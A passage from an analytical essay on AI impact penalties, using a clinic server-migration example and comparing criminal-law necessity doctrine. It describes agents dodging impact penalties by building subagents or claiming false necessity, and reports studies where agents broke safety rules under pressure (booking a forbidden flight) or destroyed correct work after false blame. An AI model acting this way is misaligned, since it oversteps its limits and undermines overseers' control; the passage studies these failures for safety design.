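If the first figure isn't strictly higher, the action receives a penalty of 1.01, which effectively forbids it. Actions that raise the unit of impact are effectively forbidden too. The check works only if designers can divide the agent's behavior into small actions. Otherwise the agent could hide the release inside a large action such as "prepare and start the migration".

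The check seems to work well at the clinic. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step of delay. If it does nothing for a step, it can still cause the outage afterwards and get 19 points, the same as it can get if it releases the server. The check forbids the release because it doesn't improve on doing nothing.

The first copy fails in the same way. An agent that ignored impact would choose the outage whether or not it had already copied half the records, so the copy also leaves the attainable score at 19. The outage itself scores 20 and passes. With the release and the copies both forbidden, the agent can either do nothing, which is worth 0, or cause the outage at once, which is worth 12 with an impact penalty weight of 1, so it causes the outage. Preventing this would take a weight above 2.5, and then the agent wouldn't move the records at all.

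A commenter on Turner's post made this objection more generally, arguing that the check forbids the first step of a modest plan whenever an agent that cared only about the task would then switch to a more aggressive plan and leave that step unused. Turner accepted that the check would forbid some harmless actions, but he preferred a check that is too strict to one that is too lax, and expected that designers could loosen it. Another participant replied that an impact measure may well block all bad behavior, but that the whole difficulty could still be in making it lenient enough to be useful.

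The check can also be too lax. If the task score includes hosting costs and the release saves 2 points of rent, it brings the attainable score to 21 and passes the check.

Turner suggests a second version for cases where designers can't divide actions finely enough. In this version, the agent follows the plan that an agent caring only about the task would follow, and stops when the plan's impact becomes too large. At the clinic, that plan is the outage. The agent would never release the server, but it would never finish the migration either.

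The check works better if the reviewer asks whether an action belongs to a gentlest way of finishing, rather than whether it brings the agent closer to the highest task score. Both copies pass this test, and the release and the immediate outage fail. An action passes exactly when its option-loss charge is zero, so this version of intent verification forbids every action with a positive charge. Like a ban on raising m, it would forbid an action for even a small overrun.

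### Acting through another agent

An agent can also restrict itself while a subagent acts for it. A subagent is a second agent that the first one builds or starts, such as another AI system or a script. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows why this defeats every penalty based on a stepwise inaction baseline without forecasts. Such a penalty compares what the agent does at each step with doing nothing. Once the subagent is running, the original agent does nothing, so its penalty is zero at every step, whatever the subagent does.

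The penalty can then apply only to building the subagent. In Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), a robot assembles a subagent from three pieces lying next to it. The robot leaves off the legs, programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then act freely, and then attaches the legs. Throughout, the robot's quickest way to the red button is still to walk there itself, so its attainable score for the button never changes and building the subagent carries no penalty.

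A fixed inaction baseline does better, but how much better depends on what the penalty measures. If it measures the state of the world, for example through a long list of variables, the subagent's effects count in full and the robot gains nothing by using one. If it measures the robot's own abilities, the robot can become more powerful than the designers intended. It can avoid the penalty by giving up control of the subagent, because a subagent standing next to the red button adds nothing to the robot's ability to press it as long as the robot can't order the subagent to do so.

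Forecasting what happens when the agent stays idle closes part of this gap. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post noted that designers could choose auxiliary goals that almost any subagent would affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the subagent was built. The forecast would then show a difference, and the robot would be penalized for building the subagent. A reply in the same discussion said that this penalty would have to be larger than the penalty for other useful things the robot could do, and that a capable subagent could adjust its behavior finely enough to keep the measured difference small.

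At the clinic, the initial-state and option-loss rules work only if the reviewer counts the steps taken by anything the agent starts. Suppose the agent starts a script, then stands by while the script causes the outage and completes the migration. If the reviewer counts only the agent's own steps, the total impact is 0 and the excess is −2. When the outcome of every action is certain, nobody can finish with less than the necessary impact, so a negative excess shows that the reviewer has missed something. But if the agent also caused 2 units of impact itself, the excess would be 0 and the reviewer would see no sign of the omission.

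A script that only releases the server is easier to handle under the option-loss charge. Suppose the script will release the server on Friday, and the agent can cancel the script before then with no impact. Starting the script leaves m at 2, so there is no charge yet. If the agent lets Friday pass, m rises to 10 and the agent is charged 8 for waiting, plus 1 for the release if the reviewer counts the script's work. If the agent can't cancel the script, m rises as soon as the script starts, and the charge applies then.

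Armstrong doubts that anyone can say in general what a subagent is. He compares a subagent to a boulder that the robot sets rolling past the red button, and sees no principled difference between a boulder that can't turn south because of its momentum and a subagent that can't because of its programming. The option-loss charge doesn't need this distinction, since it depends on whether the agent's action raises the expected necessary impact, not on what carries the action out. It does require the reviewer to predict what the script will do, which is harder when the script is a capable agent.

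Nayebi claims corrigibility guarantees for agents that spawn others, even when the five scores contain some learning error. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown. The guarantees would be relevant to whether the clinic's staff can still stop a script before Friday, but an agent can remain easy to stop while it uses up the gentle ways of doing its task.

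## What to do once only harmful ways remain

A penalty can make releasing the spare server worse for the agent than keeping it, but the server may still be lost. The agent may have misread the inventory, or released the server before anyone mentioned a migration. It can then proceed with the outage, stop and leave the records where they are, repair the loss by finding another spare server, or report to the clinic and ask what to do.

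### Proceeding or stopping at a price

Suppose the agent loses 3 points for each unit of excess impact. As before, it earns 20 points for finishing the migration through the outage and nothing for leaving it unfinished. The release has already happened and had an impact of 1. Suppose also that a clumsier method, with an impact of 30, would earn the same 20 points.

| Course after the release | Initial-state comparison | Stepwise comparison | Option-loss charge |
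|---|---|---|---|
| Outage (10) | 20 − 27 = −7 | 20 − 0 = 20 | 20 − 27 = −7 |
| Clumsier method (30) | 20 − 87 = −67 | 20 − 60 = −40 | 20 − 27 − 60 = −67 |
| Stop | −3 | 0 | −27 |

All three rules rank the outage above the clumsier method as a way to finish. The outage scores 60 points higher in every column because the clumsier method has 20 more units of impact, and each unit subtracts 3 points.

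The three methods differ on whether the agent should finish. Under the initial-state comparison, stopping is better by 4 points. Under the stepwise comparison, the outage carries no penalty, so the agent proceeds. It also proceeds under the option-loss charge, because stopping would not recover the 27 points it already lost for the release, and the outage adds no further charge.

Stopping is worth −3 if the allowance of 2 covers only a finished migration, because the release then counts in full against an agent that gives up. If the allowance also covers unfinished work, stopping is worth 0, or 3 if the agent earns credit for staying below the allowance. The agent stops in all of these cases.

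However, the agent stops only if the penalty weight k is above 2.5, because after the release the outage is worth 20 − 9k and stopping is worth −k. At the start, when the two copies were still possible, any k above 0.75 was enough to keep it away from the outage. A weight of 1 is therefore enough until the server is lost. After that, the outage is worth 11 and stopping is worth −1, so the agent goes ahead with the outage even though the comparison is fixed at the initial state.

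Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty with the right weight can stand in for a constraint, making an agent behave as if it had to obey a fixed limit. At the clinic, the right weight changes when the server disappears, so designers who tune the weight only on jobs that go well will probably set it too low for jobs that go badly.

### When the release was a mistake

A charge can only deter an agent that expects it. If the inventory lists the spare server as unused, the agent expects a 3-point charge for releasing it and doesn't know that the release will remove the gentle way. The option-loss charge then fails to prevent the release, and afterward it fails to discourage the outage as well.

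If the option-loss charge works as intended, agents that understand their situation don't release the server, so those that end up without one have mostly made a mistake or had bad luck. Under the rule, these agents face no penalty for the outage.

One could argue again, as for the stepwise comparison, that the agent should ignore the past and choose among the options that still exist. Forbidding the outage only when the agent created the need for it, as some legal rules do for people, could also leave the clinic worse off.

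Even if the agent ignores the past, it should count the harm still to come. If each unit of impact really does 3 points of harm to the clinic, the outage does 30 points of harm for a benefit of 20, and the clinic is better off without it. If the lease on the old server is about to end and losing the records would do 50 points of harm, the outage is the better choice. Both calculations count all 10 units of impact, and neither depends on who removed the server. The stepwise and option-loss rules leave those 10 units out, which amounts to assuming that the task is worth finishing however much harm that now requires.

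### A cap on total impact

Now suppose the clinic caps total impact at 4 instead of penalizing it. The release has used 1, which leaves 3, and the outage would use 10. The agent has to stop, however large the reward is. The cap protects the clinic from a mistaken agent but, as with the burst pipe, it can also cause the clinic to lose its records.

The cap can rule out repairs too. If the agent can get the old server back at an impact of 1, it can still make the two copies, for a total of exactly 4. If it has to set up a new server at an impact of 3, the total is 6, which exceeds the cap. An agent that checks only its next step could set up the new server, reach the cap, and have no room left to copy anything. The agent should check that its whole remaining plan fits under the cap before it starts.

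A person at the clinic could raise the cap in small steps. With the cap at 6, the agent could set up the new server and make the copies, but the outage would not be possible until the cap reached 11. Raising the cap straight from 4 to 11 would permit both options, and an agent that earns more for the outage would choose the outage. A cap that follows m(s) automatically would be worse, since it would rise as soon as the agent lost the server.

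### Repairing the loss

The claim that only the outage remained was false, because the agent could set up the new server. If setting it up has an impact of 3, the agent can finish with a total impact as low as 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, not 10.

With m correctly set at 5 and a price of 3, the sums are:

| Course after the release | Initial-state comparison | Stepwise comparison | Option-loss charge |
|---|---|---|---|
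| New server, then two copies | 14 − 12 = 2 | 14 − 0 = 14 | 14 − 12 = 2 |
| Outage | 20 − 27 = −7 | 20 − 15 = 5 | 20 − 12 − 15 = −7 |
| Stop | −3 | 0 | −12 |

The repair now scores highest under every rule, but the stepwise and option-loss results depend on somebody knowing that the repair exists. If the reviewer accepts the agent's figure of 10, both rules again give the outage no penalty, and its reward of 20 exceeds the 14 for the copies, provided the agent gets no credit for discovering a gentler way. Under the initial-state comparison, a false claim of necessity gains the agent nothing because the totals are still 6 and 11, although the agent still has to think of the repair.

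Agents often recover from their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents working on websites, documents and spreadsheets. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors without outside help. They recovered from about 55% of errors in a set of desktop and browser tasks and 33% in a separate set of web tasks. An agent that gave up after every error would therefore abandon a lot of work it could have finished.

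These figures don't show how much harm the recoveries did. Duan and colleagues count an error as resolved when the obstacle it created is gone, whether the agent reversed its error or found another valid path. If an agent caused an outage to get the records onto the new server, its error might well count as resolved.

They recommend intervening when an agent is unlikely to recover and otherwise letting it continue. They predict recovery from the task's goal and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. This could give the wrong advice in the clinic's case. The agent is very likely to get past the missing server by causing the outage, and the release that made the outage necessary may have happened more than five steps earlier.

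In 172 of the 725 recoveries, there was no identifiable point at which the agent recognized its error. A reviewer who relied on the agent's own account of what went wrong would have little information in those cases.

### Stopping safely

The things an agent has started can continue after the agent stops acting. Yudkowsky's *Abortable plans* gives the example of an AI that paints a car pink by building self-replicating nanomachines. Pressing the AI's off-switch may not stop the nanomachines it has already made. In an abortable plan, the AI builds them to quietly destroy themselves on command. The steps already taken and the abort procedure must together have minimal impact on the world.

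Suppose the agent at the clinic can abandon the migration after the first copy by deleting the duplicated records, which has an impact of 1. The total impact of the copy and the deletion is then 2. After the release, it can abandon the migration without doing anything more, for a total of 1. So the job can still be easy to abandon after the agent has made it harmful to finish, and a test for abortability alone wouldn't catch the release.

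The agent can't abandon the outage so easily. If it starts the outage in the morning and gives up at noon, patients will have gone half a day without records, and the staff will still have to bring every system back. The agent should therefore stop or ask before the outage begins.

Simply stopping isn't always safe, for example when an agent is driving a car. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a fallback policy known to be safe, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider it an open problem for tasks that need continuous control. For the car, the fallback might be to slow down and pull over, which requires working brakes and somewhere to stop. An agent that uses up its safe ways of stopping creates a problem like the clinic's, but m(s) doesn't reflect this because it only covers ways of finishing.

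The clinic has a milder version of this problem. If the lease on the old server ends on Friday, the agent can stop on Monday without causing harm. But if it stops on Thursday night without telling anyone, the staff have only hours to save the records, so a safe stop has to include a handover to them.

Some evidence suggests that current agents stop more often if their instructions specify when to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 cases in ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the responses of tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The instructions in these cases are harmless but leave out something important. Each model ran under three conditions: no explicit option to quit, permission to quit, and detailed instructions on when it must quit. Another language model rated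 safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Permission alone raised the average safety score by 0.17. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by just 0.03, but the models varied a great deal:

| Model | Safety without a quit option | Safety with detailed instructions | Change in helpfulness | Cases in which it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.008 | 2.223 | −0.015 | 72.2% |
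| GPT-4o | 0.894 | 1.866 | −0.312 | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.783 | 2.113 | −0.056 | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.450 | 0.410 | +0.034 | 0% |

In one example, the user wants to move all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. When the agent was only told it could quit, it noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money to the first address. With the detailed instructions, it stopped and asked which address to use.

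The small average loss in helpfulness probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary work. The test cases leave out information and the simulator is set up to make failures likely, so quitting is often the right response in these tests.

The detailed instructions require the agent to quit if it can't rule out bad consequences for any of its possible next actions, but not to quit if some other action is definitely safe. Like the stepwise comparison, they consider only the options that exist now, but they require the agent to stop when no safe option is left instead of permitting the least harmful one. They might not prevent a mistaken release at the clinic, because the agent could think the release was safe. Bonagiri and colleagues didn't test agents that had removed their own safe options.

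### When agents carry on

An agent under pressure to finish may break a rule instead of stopping. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks that conflicted with their safety rules. In one, the user urgently needed to reach Tokyo by 09:00, but the agent was not allowed to book flights. The agent searched the railway timetables, found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight "as an exception". Without the signs of urgency, the agent reported that no permitted route existed.

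The study adapted three existing sets of agent tasks, added a medical scenario, and compared agents' behaviour under low and high pressure. Safety adherence is the average share of applicable constraints that the agent satisfied.

| Model | Safety adherence, low to high pressure | Goal success, low to high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 to 0.545 | 0.609 to 0.690 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 to 0.468 | 0.663 to 0.585 |
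| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 to 0.397 | 0.481 to 0.500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 to 0.328 | 0.122 to 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 to 0.322 | 0.131 to 0.092 |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically give up safety to achieve their goals. Safety adherence clearly fell, but the evidence that agents gave it up to achieve their goals is weaker, since goal success rose for only two of the five models.

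The success score is also hard to interpret. A run counts as a success if the agent reaches its goal, even by breaking a rule, or if no permitted plan exists and the agent refuses with a proper explanation. Because the score combines these outcomes, it doesn't show how many agents would have caused the clinic's outage.

One remedy the researchers tried is relevant to claims of necessity. When they kept the planning part of the agent away from signals of urgency and failed attempts, Gemini's adherence fell by 0.125 instead of 0.224. Asking GPT-4o to criticize its own plan didn't help. Its adherence fell by 0.180 with the self-criticism and 0.166 without it. This is modest evidence for having somebody other than the hurried agent look for repairs, preferably somebody who isn't under the same deadline.

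In all these tasks, the researchers or the environment blocked the permitted way. The experiments don't test whether an agent would block that way itself, or whether it behaves differently after blocking it by mistake.

### Reporting and asking

Sending a message to the clinic has almost no impact and leaves the agent's other options open. But it takes time, and the agent may lose its reward if the clinic refuses. Under the stepwise comparison, proceeding is worth 20 to the agent and a refusal is worth 0, so an agent that only maximizes its score has a reason not to ask. The clinic therefore needs to require the agent to ask.

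Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback, especially where the penalty conflicts with the task reward. Whether this works at the clinic depends on the penalty rule. Under the initial-state comparison, the signal comes before the outage. Under the option-loss charge, it comes before the release, which is better, but only if the agent knows what the release will do. Under the stepwise comparison, neither action has a penalty, so there is no signal. Requiring a report whenever m has risen, whatever the cause, would be safer because it would cover the burst pipe as well as the mistaken release.

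An agent can recover from some setbacks without reporting them. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of tool error. If a connection drops, the agent can try again, as long as repeating the action is safe. If the error message names a value to change, the agent can correct it. If the agent lacks permission, it can't fix the problem and should stop and tell the user. An error such as a missing file has no single right response, because the agent may need to try another path, run another command or report the problem. The missing server seems to belong with the missing file. An agent that responds by looking for another path may choose the one that causes the outage.

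Requiring confirmation before a destructive action is a common safeguard. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a simulated office in which a run counts as safe only if, among other things, the user confirms a proposal before every deletion, sent message or other irreversible step. In one set of tests, a small model without the special training made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends. A confirmation rule would make the clinic's agent pause before the outage. But the agent could follow the rule and still cause the outage, because a busy administrator will probably agree if it asks, "Only the outage will work; shall I proceed?"

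The administrator needs enough information to test the claim of necessity:

- **The options recorded at the start.** At the clinic, these were two copies through the spare server, with an impact of 2, and the outage, with an impact of 10. The list has to date from before the agent's first action. Otherwise an agent could leave out the option that it later removed.
- **What removed each option.** The report should say which action made the spare server unavailable, when it happened and who took it. The hosting company's log is better evidence for this than the agent's memory.
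- **Whether the agent considered a repair.** It should say whether it tried to get the old server back, what a new one would involve, and why it rejected either.

From these three entries, the administrator can see that the agent released the server, that a new server would let the job finish at an impact of 5, and that nobody needs to take the clinic offline.

The timing of the report matters as much as its contents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 documented failures of deployed AI agents. It concludes that what people can do about a failure depends on how much the agent completes between the times it involves them, and that this is set at deployment. A clinic that hears from its agent only at the end will learn about the release and the outage together. Approving every step would avoid that, but few people would want to do it for a long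 migration. The paper argues that users need controls between these extremes, and a mandatory report when m rises would be one.

### False blame and harmful repairs

An agent can also wrongly believe it made a mistake. If a colleague blames it for a fault it didn't cause, it may try to fix something that was working. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAVE-BENCH to measure this. Each of its 365 tasks begins with correct work that the agent has either just completed or taken over. The agent then sees a message or document that falsely attributes a later problem to that work. It has evidence that supports the work but can't check the facts that would show whether the work caused the problem. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

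In one task, a website's security certificate is blamed for errors. There is no replacement certificate, and removing the current one would cut off secure connections to the site. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged these facts and removed the certificate anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the provider to check.

Mao and colleagues tested 14 recent models in the coding tool Claude Code. The share of runs that damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. They measured damage by replaying later events, such as attempts to connect to the website, on whatever the agent left behind. Many of the stronger models' harmful repairs came after the agent had found and cited the evidence against making them.

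Agents also accepted false blame at very different rates, from 3.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 68.7% for Qwen-3.5-9B. That is a good reason to check a log to find out what happened to the spare server. If an administrator asks, "Did you release it?", an agent that didn't may say it did and then try unnecessarily to make up for it.

In tests with two models across four agent programs, 41.9% of runs did damage without safeguards. A written rule that the agent must present new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work cut this to 13.2%. A gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time cut it to 11.9%. Using the gate only when the agent showed signs of accepting false blame or ignoring evidence cut it to 10.8%. The clinic could adapt the evidence rule by requiring proof, before the agent starts the outage, that the gentle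 ways are gone and nobody can restore them.

In CAVE-BENCH, the accused work is always correct, so an agent that never changed anything in response to a complaint would do no damage. If that agent had really released the clinic's spare server, it would leave the clinic without one and wouldn't look for a replacement. Mao and colleagues say researchers could extend the design to justified accusations, which would be closer to the clinic's problem.

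Real incidents don't yet fill this gap. The repositories that Wang and colleagues used summarize media reports, and how the person and agent interacted is among the details they record least consistently. A report that an agent deleted something while fixing a fault doesn't show that the agent caused the fault, or that a less harmful repair had been available earlier. First-hand accounts that do show this order of events are hard to find, partly because few organizations record which options their agent had at the start.

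## How criminal law judges a necessity the actor created

A person who does harm to prevent greater harm can sometimes avoid conviction by pleading necessity, which American lawyers also call "choice of evils" or "lesser evils". In the 1590s, Francis Bacon gave the example of pulling down another man's house to keep a fire from spreading along the street. He also thought that people whose own fault created the necessity should never have the defence, as DeGirolami recounts in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils* (2009). Lawyers still disagree about that exception, and their reasons are also relevant to an agent that has released its own spare server.

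Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, describes a case that later writers have taken up. A defective muffler on a camper starts a forest fire that threatens a town. The driver saves the town by burning somebody's field as a firebreak, a strip with nothing left to burn, and prosecutors charge him with arson for burning the field. If lightning had started the forest fire, he would have a necessity defence. In another version, a man Robinson calls a "grand schemer" starts the forest fire on purpose so that the danger to the town will justify burning his enemy's farm.

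At the clinic, releasing the spare server corresponds to starting the forest fire, and the outage corresponds to burning the field.

### What American law does

DeGirolami writes that virtually every American jurisdiction denies the necessity defence to people who culpably created the need for it. But his survey in the same article found that, as of 2009, a significant number of states had not addressed the question and Kansas had not adopted the defence. He found no state that expressly allowed it for someone who had created the emergency on purpose.

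Colorado had one of the strictest rules. It denied the necessity defence if the defendant's conduct played any part in causing the emergency, even if he had no reason to expect it. The Model Penal Code is a model statute on which many states have based their laws. According to its commentary, such a rule, taken literally, would deny the defence to a man who speeds to get his pregnant wife to hospital, since he helped cause the pregnancy.

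New York's rule, the most common one in the survey, denies the defence only if the driver was at fault. Robinson objects that such a rule treats a careless driver like someone who starts a fire deliberately. Both lose the defence, so a court could convict both of arson, an intentional crime.

The Model Penal Code avoids this by making the loss of the defence depend on the degree of fault. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. Under section 3.02(2), someone who was reckless or negligent in creating the situation loses the defence only against charges for which that degree of fault is enough to convict. The same rule applies to someone who was careless in judging whether the act was necessary, for instance if the driver didn't notice that a river already protected the town.

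So a driver who should have noticed the defective muffler can't plead necessity against a charge of negligently burning the field, but he can still plead it against a charge of intentionally burning it. If he knew about the danger and drove anyway, he also loses the defence against charges that require recklessness.

The subsection doesn't mention people who create the emergency purposely or knowingly, so a literal reading seems to leave the grand schemer with a defence that the careless driver lacks. DeGirolami avoids this result by reading the Code as barring the defence whenever the person's fault in creating the emergency matches the fault that the offence requires. On that reading, the schemer has no defence to arson.

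Robinson also sees a problem with the word "fault", because the driver could be negligent about several different things. He might be negligent in having a defective muffler, in not foreseeing a forest fire, or in not foreseeing that the fire would threaten a town and force somebody to burn a field. He could easily be negligent about the muffler without being negligent in failing to foresee that somebody would have to burn the field.

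### Robinson, Alexander and DeGirolami on the firebreak

Robinson would let the driver keep his defence for burning the field, however the forest fire started. Once the town is in danger, society wants anyone who can make a firebreak to make one, and the threat of punishment would discourage the driver. Without the defence, the field's owner could also lawfully stop him, even if the owner cared more about his crop than about the people in the town. And if a neighbour helped burn the field, the neighbour's act would be justified while the driver's identical act would be a crime.

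He would punish the driver for starting the forest fire instead. The punishment would depend on the driver's state of mind, when he started the fire, about the burning of the field. A driver who started the fire so that the field would burn is liable for intentionally causing its destruction. A driver who knew that he might start a fire and make a firebreak necessary is liable for recklessly causing the field's destruction. A driver who wasn't even negligent about the field's destruction is liable only for whatever offence he committed in starting the fire. The driver also keeps a strong reason to save the town, because he may be liable for the additional harm if it burns.

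Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, reaches a similar result and thinks there was never a theoretical problem to solve, because a court should judge a person's culpability separately each time he acts. The schemer was wrong to start the fire, and being right to burn the field later doesn't change how culpable he was for starting it.

Alexander's own example has the same structure. Alice breaches a dam because she wants to flood Ben's farm, then diverts the water onto it to save a town. Diverting the water is right, and arguably she has a duty to do it because she caused the danger, but she is still culpable for breaching the dam. Alexander thinks the Model Penal Code comes close to getting this right.

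He also notes that Kimberly Ferzan, his co-author on an earlier book, appears to disagree with him about people who provoke an attack and then defend themselves. That dispute is about self-defence, so it doesn't settle the firebreak case.

DeGirolami defends the bar, arguing that whether an act is justified depends partly on the events that led to it, as well as on the good it does at the time. His main example, adapted from an appeal he argued as a prosecutor, is a drunk man called Joe who drives his badly injured girlfriend Jane to hospital. DeGirolami thinks that whether Joe had stabbed her first matters to how we judge the drive. If he had, the drive may still have been the best thing left to do, but its justification is weaker.

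DeGirolami also accuses Robinson of inconsistency. Robinson says that burning the field is justified whatever the person's past or present state of mind, yet he would hold the schemer responsible for the burning because of the schemer's earlier intention. DeGirolami thinks the intention and the act it leads to belong together, so a court shouldn't approve of one while punishing the other. The objection seems answerable, because a person can be responsible for making a harmful act necessary and still be right to carry it out, as Alexander's account of Alice makes fairly clear.

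DeGirolami's bar isn't absolute. He would presume that a person has no defence if he purposely, knowingly or recklessly committed a crime that directly caused the emergency. The defendant could challenge the presumption with evidence that:

- he didn't commit such a crime with that degree of fault;
- the crime didn't directly cause the emergency; or
- the harm he prevented clearly and substantially outweighed the harm he did.

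If he produced such evidence on any one of these points, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that his act was unjustified. Sacrificing a field to save a town might well satisfy the last condition, so even the schemer might keep the defence.

The table shows how each approach treats the burning of the field. The column for the Model Penal Code follows DeGirolami's reading.

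| How the forest fire started | New York | Model Penal Code | Robinson | DeGirolami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | Defence | Defence | Defence | Defence |
| The driver's negligence | No defence | No defence to charges requiring only negligence | Defence, but possible liability for negligently causing the field to burn | Defence |
| The driver's recklessness | No defence | No defence to charges requiring recklessness or less | Defence, but possible liability for recklessly causing the field to burn | Presumption against the defence, if his conduct was criminal |
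| A scheme to burn the field | No defence | No defence | Defence, but liability for intentionally causing the field to burn | Presumption against the defence |

### Comparing these views with the rules for agents

None of these writers discusses AI agents, so the comparison with impact rules is not theirs.

Robinson's approach resembles the option-loss charge. Under his approach, the schemer's liability for burning the field comes from starting the forest fire, not from the burning itself. Similarly, the clinic's agent incurs a charge of 9 for releasing the server and none for the outage.

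Alexander's approach is even closer, because he thinks the results of an act don't affect how culpable it was. If the agent runs a risky stress test on the spare server, its option-loss charge is the same whether or not the server breaks. Robinson's draft statute, by contrast, imposes full liability only if the later act takes place, although the schemer could still be guilty of an attempt. An agent that releases the server and then gives up the migration still incurs the full option-loss charge.

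A legal bar resembles the initial-state comparison, under which the outage still counts for 10 against an allowance of 2. But this comparison is stricter than any of the bars. If a burst pipe destroys the server, the agent's allowance stays at 2, whereas even in Colorado the driver could plead necessity after a lightning strike. A rule that raised the allowance after a burst pipe but not after the agent's own release would match the bars more closely. The clinic would then have to find out who or what removed the server, and under a version modelled on New York's rule, it would also have to decide whether the agent was at fault.

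The stepwise comparison resembles a necessity defence with no exception for people who created the emergency. According to Robinson, George Fletcher proposed something similar, but would have made the person compensate the field's owner, which the stepwise comparison doesn't require. DeGirolami's survey is some evidence that people find it unfair to allow the defence when somebody creates the emergency on purpose. It is weaker evidence about how to build an agent, since a rule can seem unfair and still produce good behaviour.

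Robinson also points out that a bar on the defence tends to affect only the person who burns the field himself, so a schemer could start the forest fire and leave somebody else to make the firebreak. The initial-state comparison has the same weakness if the reviewer counts only the agent's own steps. An agent that releases the server and leaves the clinic's staff to cause the outage has a total impact of 1, which is within its allowance. Its option-loss charge is 9, whoever causes the outage.

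### Two meanings of "necessary"

The driver has a defence because the town would otherwise burn. Courts also commonly require an imminent danger and no reasonable legal alternative. By contrast, m(s) measures the least harm needed to finish the task.

Suppose the lease on the old server runs for another year. The agent can stop without hurting anybody, so the reasoning behind the necessity defence wouldn't excuse the outage, even if a burst pipe had destroyed the spare. The stepwise and option-loss rules would still let the agent cause the outage without further penalty. They are more lenient here than Robinson or Alexander, who approve the later act only because it prevents something worse.

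The analogy fits much better if the lease ends tomorrow and losing the records would be far worse than a day offline. The outage is then the lesser evil in the legal sense, and the remaining question is how much the agent's earlier release should count against it.

### Judging the past and steering the next choice

A court judges the driver's firebreak after the fire is out, although the prospect of a verdict may affect what people do in an emergency. An impact rule is directly part of how the agent chooses its next action, so Robinson's worry about discouraging the firebreak is more pressing for agents than for people.

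If the agent has already released the server and loses 3 points for each unit of excess impact, the initial-state comparison makes stopping better for it than causing the outage. It will therefore stop on the night before the lease ends and let the clinic lose its records, unless the designers have included that loss in its reward or its impact. Under the option-loss charge, it goes ahead with the outage and saves the records, but it also goes ahead when the lease has a year left.

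DeGirolami's last exception suggests how to soften the initial-state comparison. The clinic could normally hold the agent to its original allowance, but permit the outage when stopping would clearly do substantially more harm. A person at the clinic should probably make that judgement, since an agent trying to finish has a reason to exaggerate the danger of stopping.

The law also gives the person who caused the danger a reason to put it right. If the driver lets the town burn, he may be liable for the town as well as the forest. Designers could copy this by holding an agent that has lost the less harmful option responsible for any harm from leaving the task undone. The agent would then have a reason to choose the outage when the records are at risk, but not when stopping is harmless.

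DeGirolami's main argument for the bar is about desert, the punishment a wrongdoer deserves. This argument doesn't apply to impact penalties, because designers penalize an agent to change what it does, whether or not it deserves the penalty. Anyone who favours the initial-state comparison therefore needs a different argument, such as that the comparison protects against false claims of necessity.

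Deterrence may work better on AI agents than on people. DeGirolami doubts that the prospect of losing a defence to a drunk-driving charge would deter a man about to attack his girlfriend. But an agent that calculates its penalties in advance would take every expected charge into account.

### Evidence of intent

Except under the strictest rules, these legal approaches depend on what the person knew or intended. Robinson admits that knowledge and intent are harder to prove when the harmful act comes later. A jury would have to decide what the driver thought, while driving, about a field he had not yet burned, and it couldn't simply infer this from the burning. Robinson considers making defendants disprove their fault once there is some evidence of it, but warns that US Supreme Court decisions may rule this out. A clinic supervising software is free to use such a rule. The clinic could presume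 that the agent was at fault for any rise in m that followed one of the agent's actions, and ask the agent for logs that show otherwise.

The impact rules need no evidence of intent, but they also can't copy the law's distinctions between a scheme, a risk knowingly taken and an innocent mistake. The option-loss charge could imitate part of this by changing the information used to calculate m. Suppose the inventory wrongly lists the spare server as unused, and the agent releases it:

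- If the reviewer uses the actual state of the clinic, m rises from 2 to 10 and the agent pays 9, however reasonable its mistake was.
- If the reviewer uses what the agent believed, m stays at 2 and the agent pays 1.
- If the reviewer uses what a careful check would have revealed, the agent pays 9 when one call to the hosting company would have exposed the error, and 1 when nobody could have known.

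The version based on what a careful check would have shown is closest to negligence. A version based on the agent's own beliefs would reward the agent for not checking, which is a serious fault in a rule meant to protect gentler options.

Robinson objects to penalizing blameless people, and a penalty based on the actual state would fall on a blameless agent. Fairness is a weaker objection when the penalty is a training signal. An agent that repeatedly receives a penalty of 9 for releasing servers that the inventory wrongly listed as unused could learn to check that a server is unused before releasing it.
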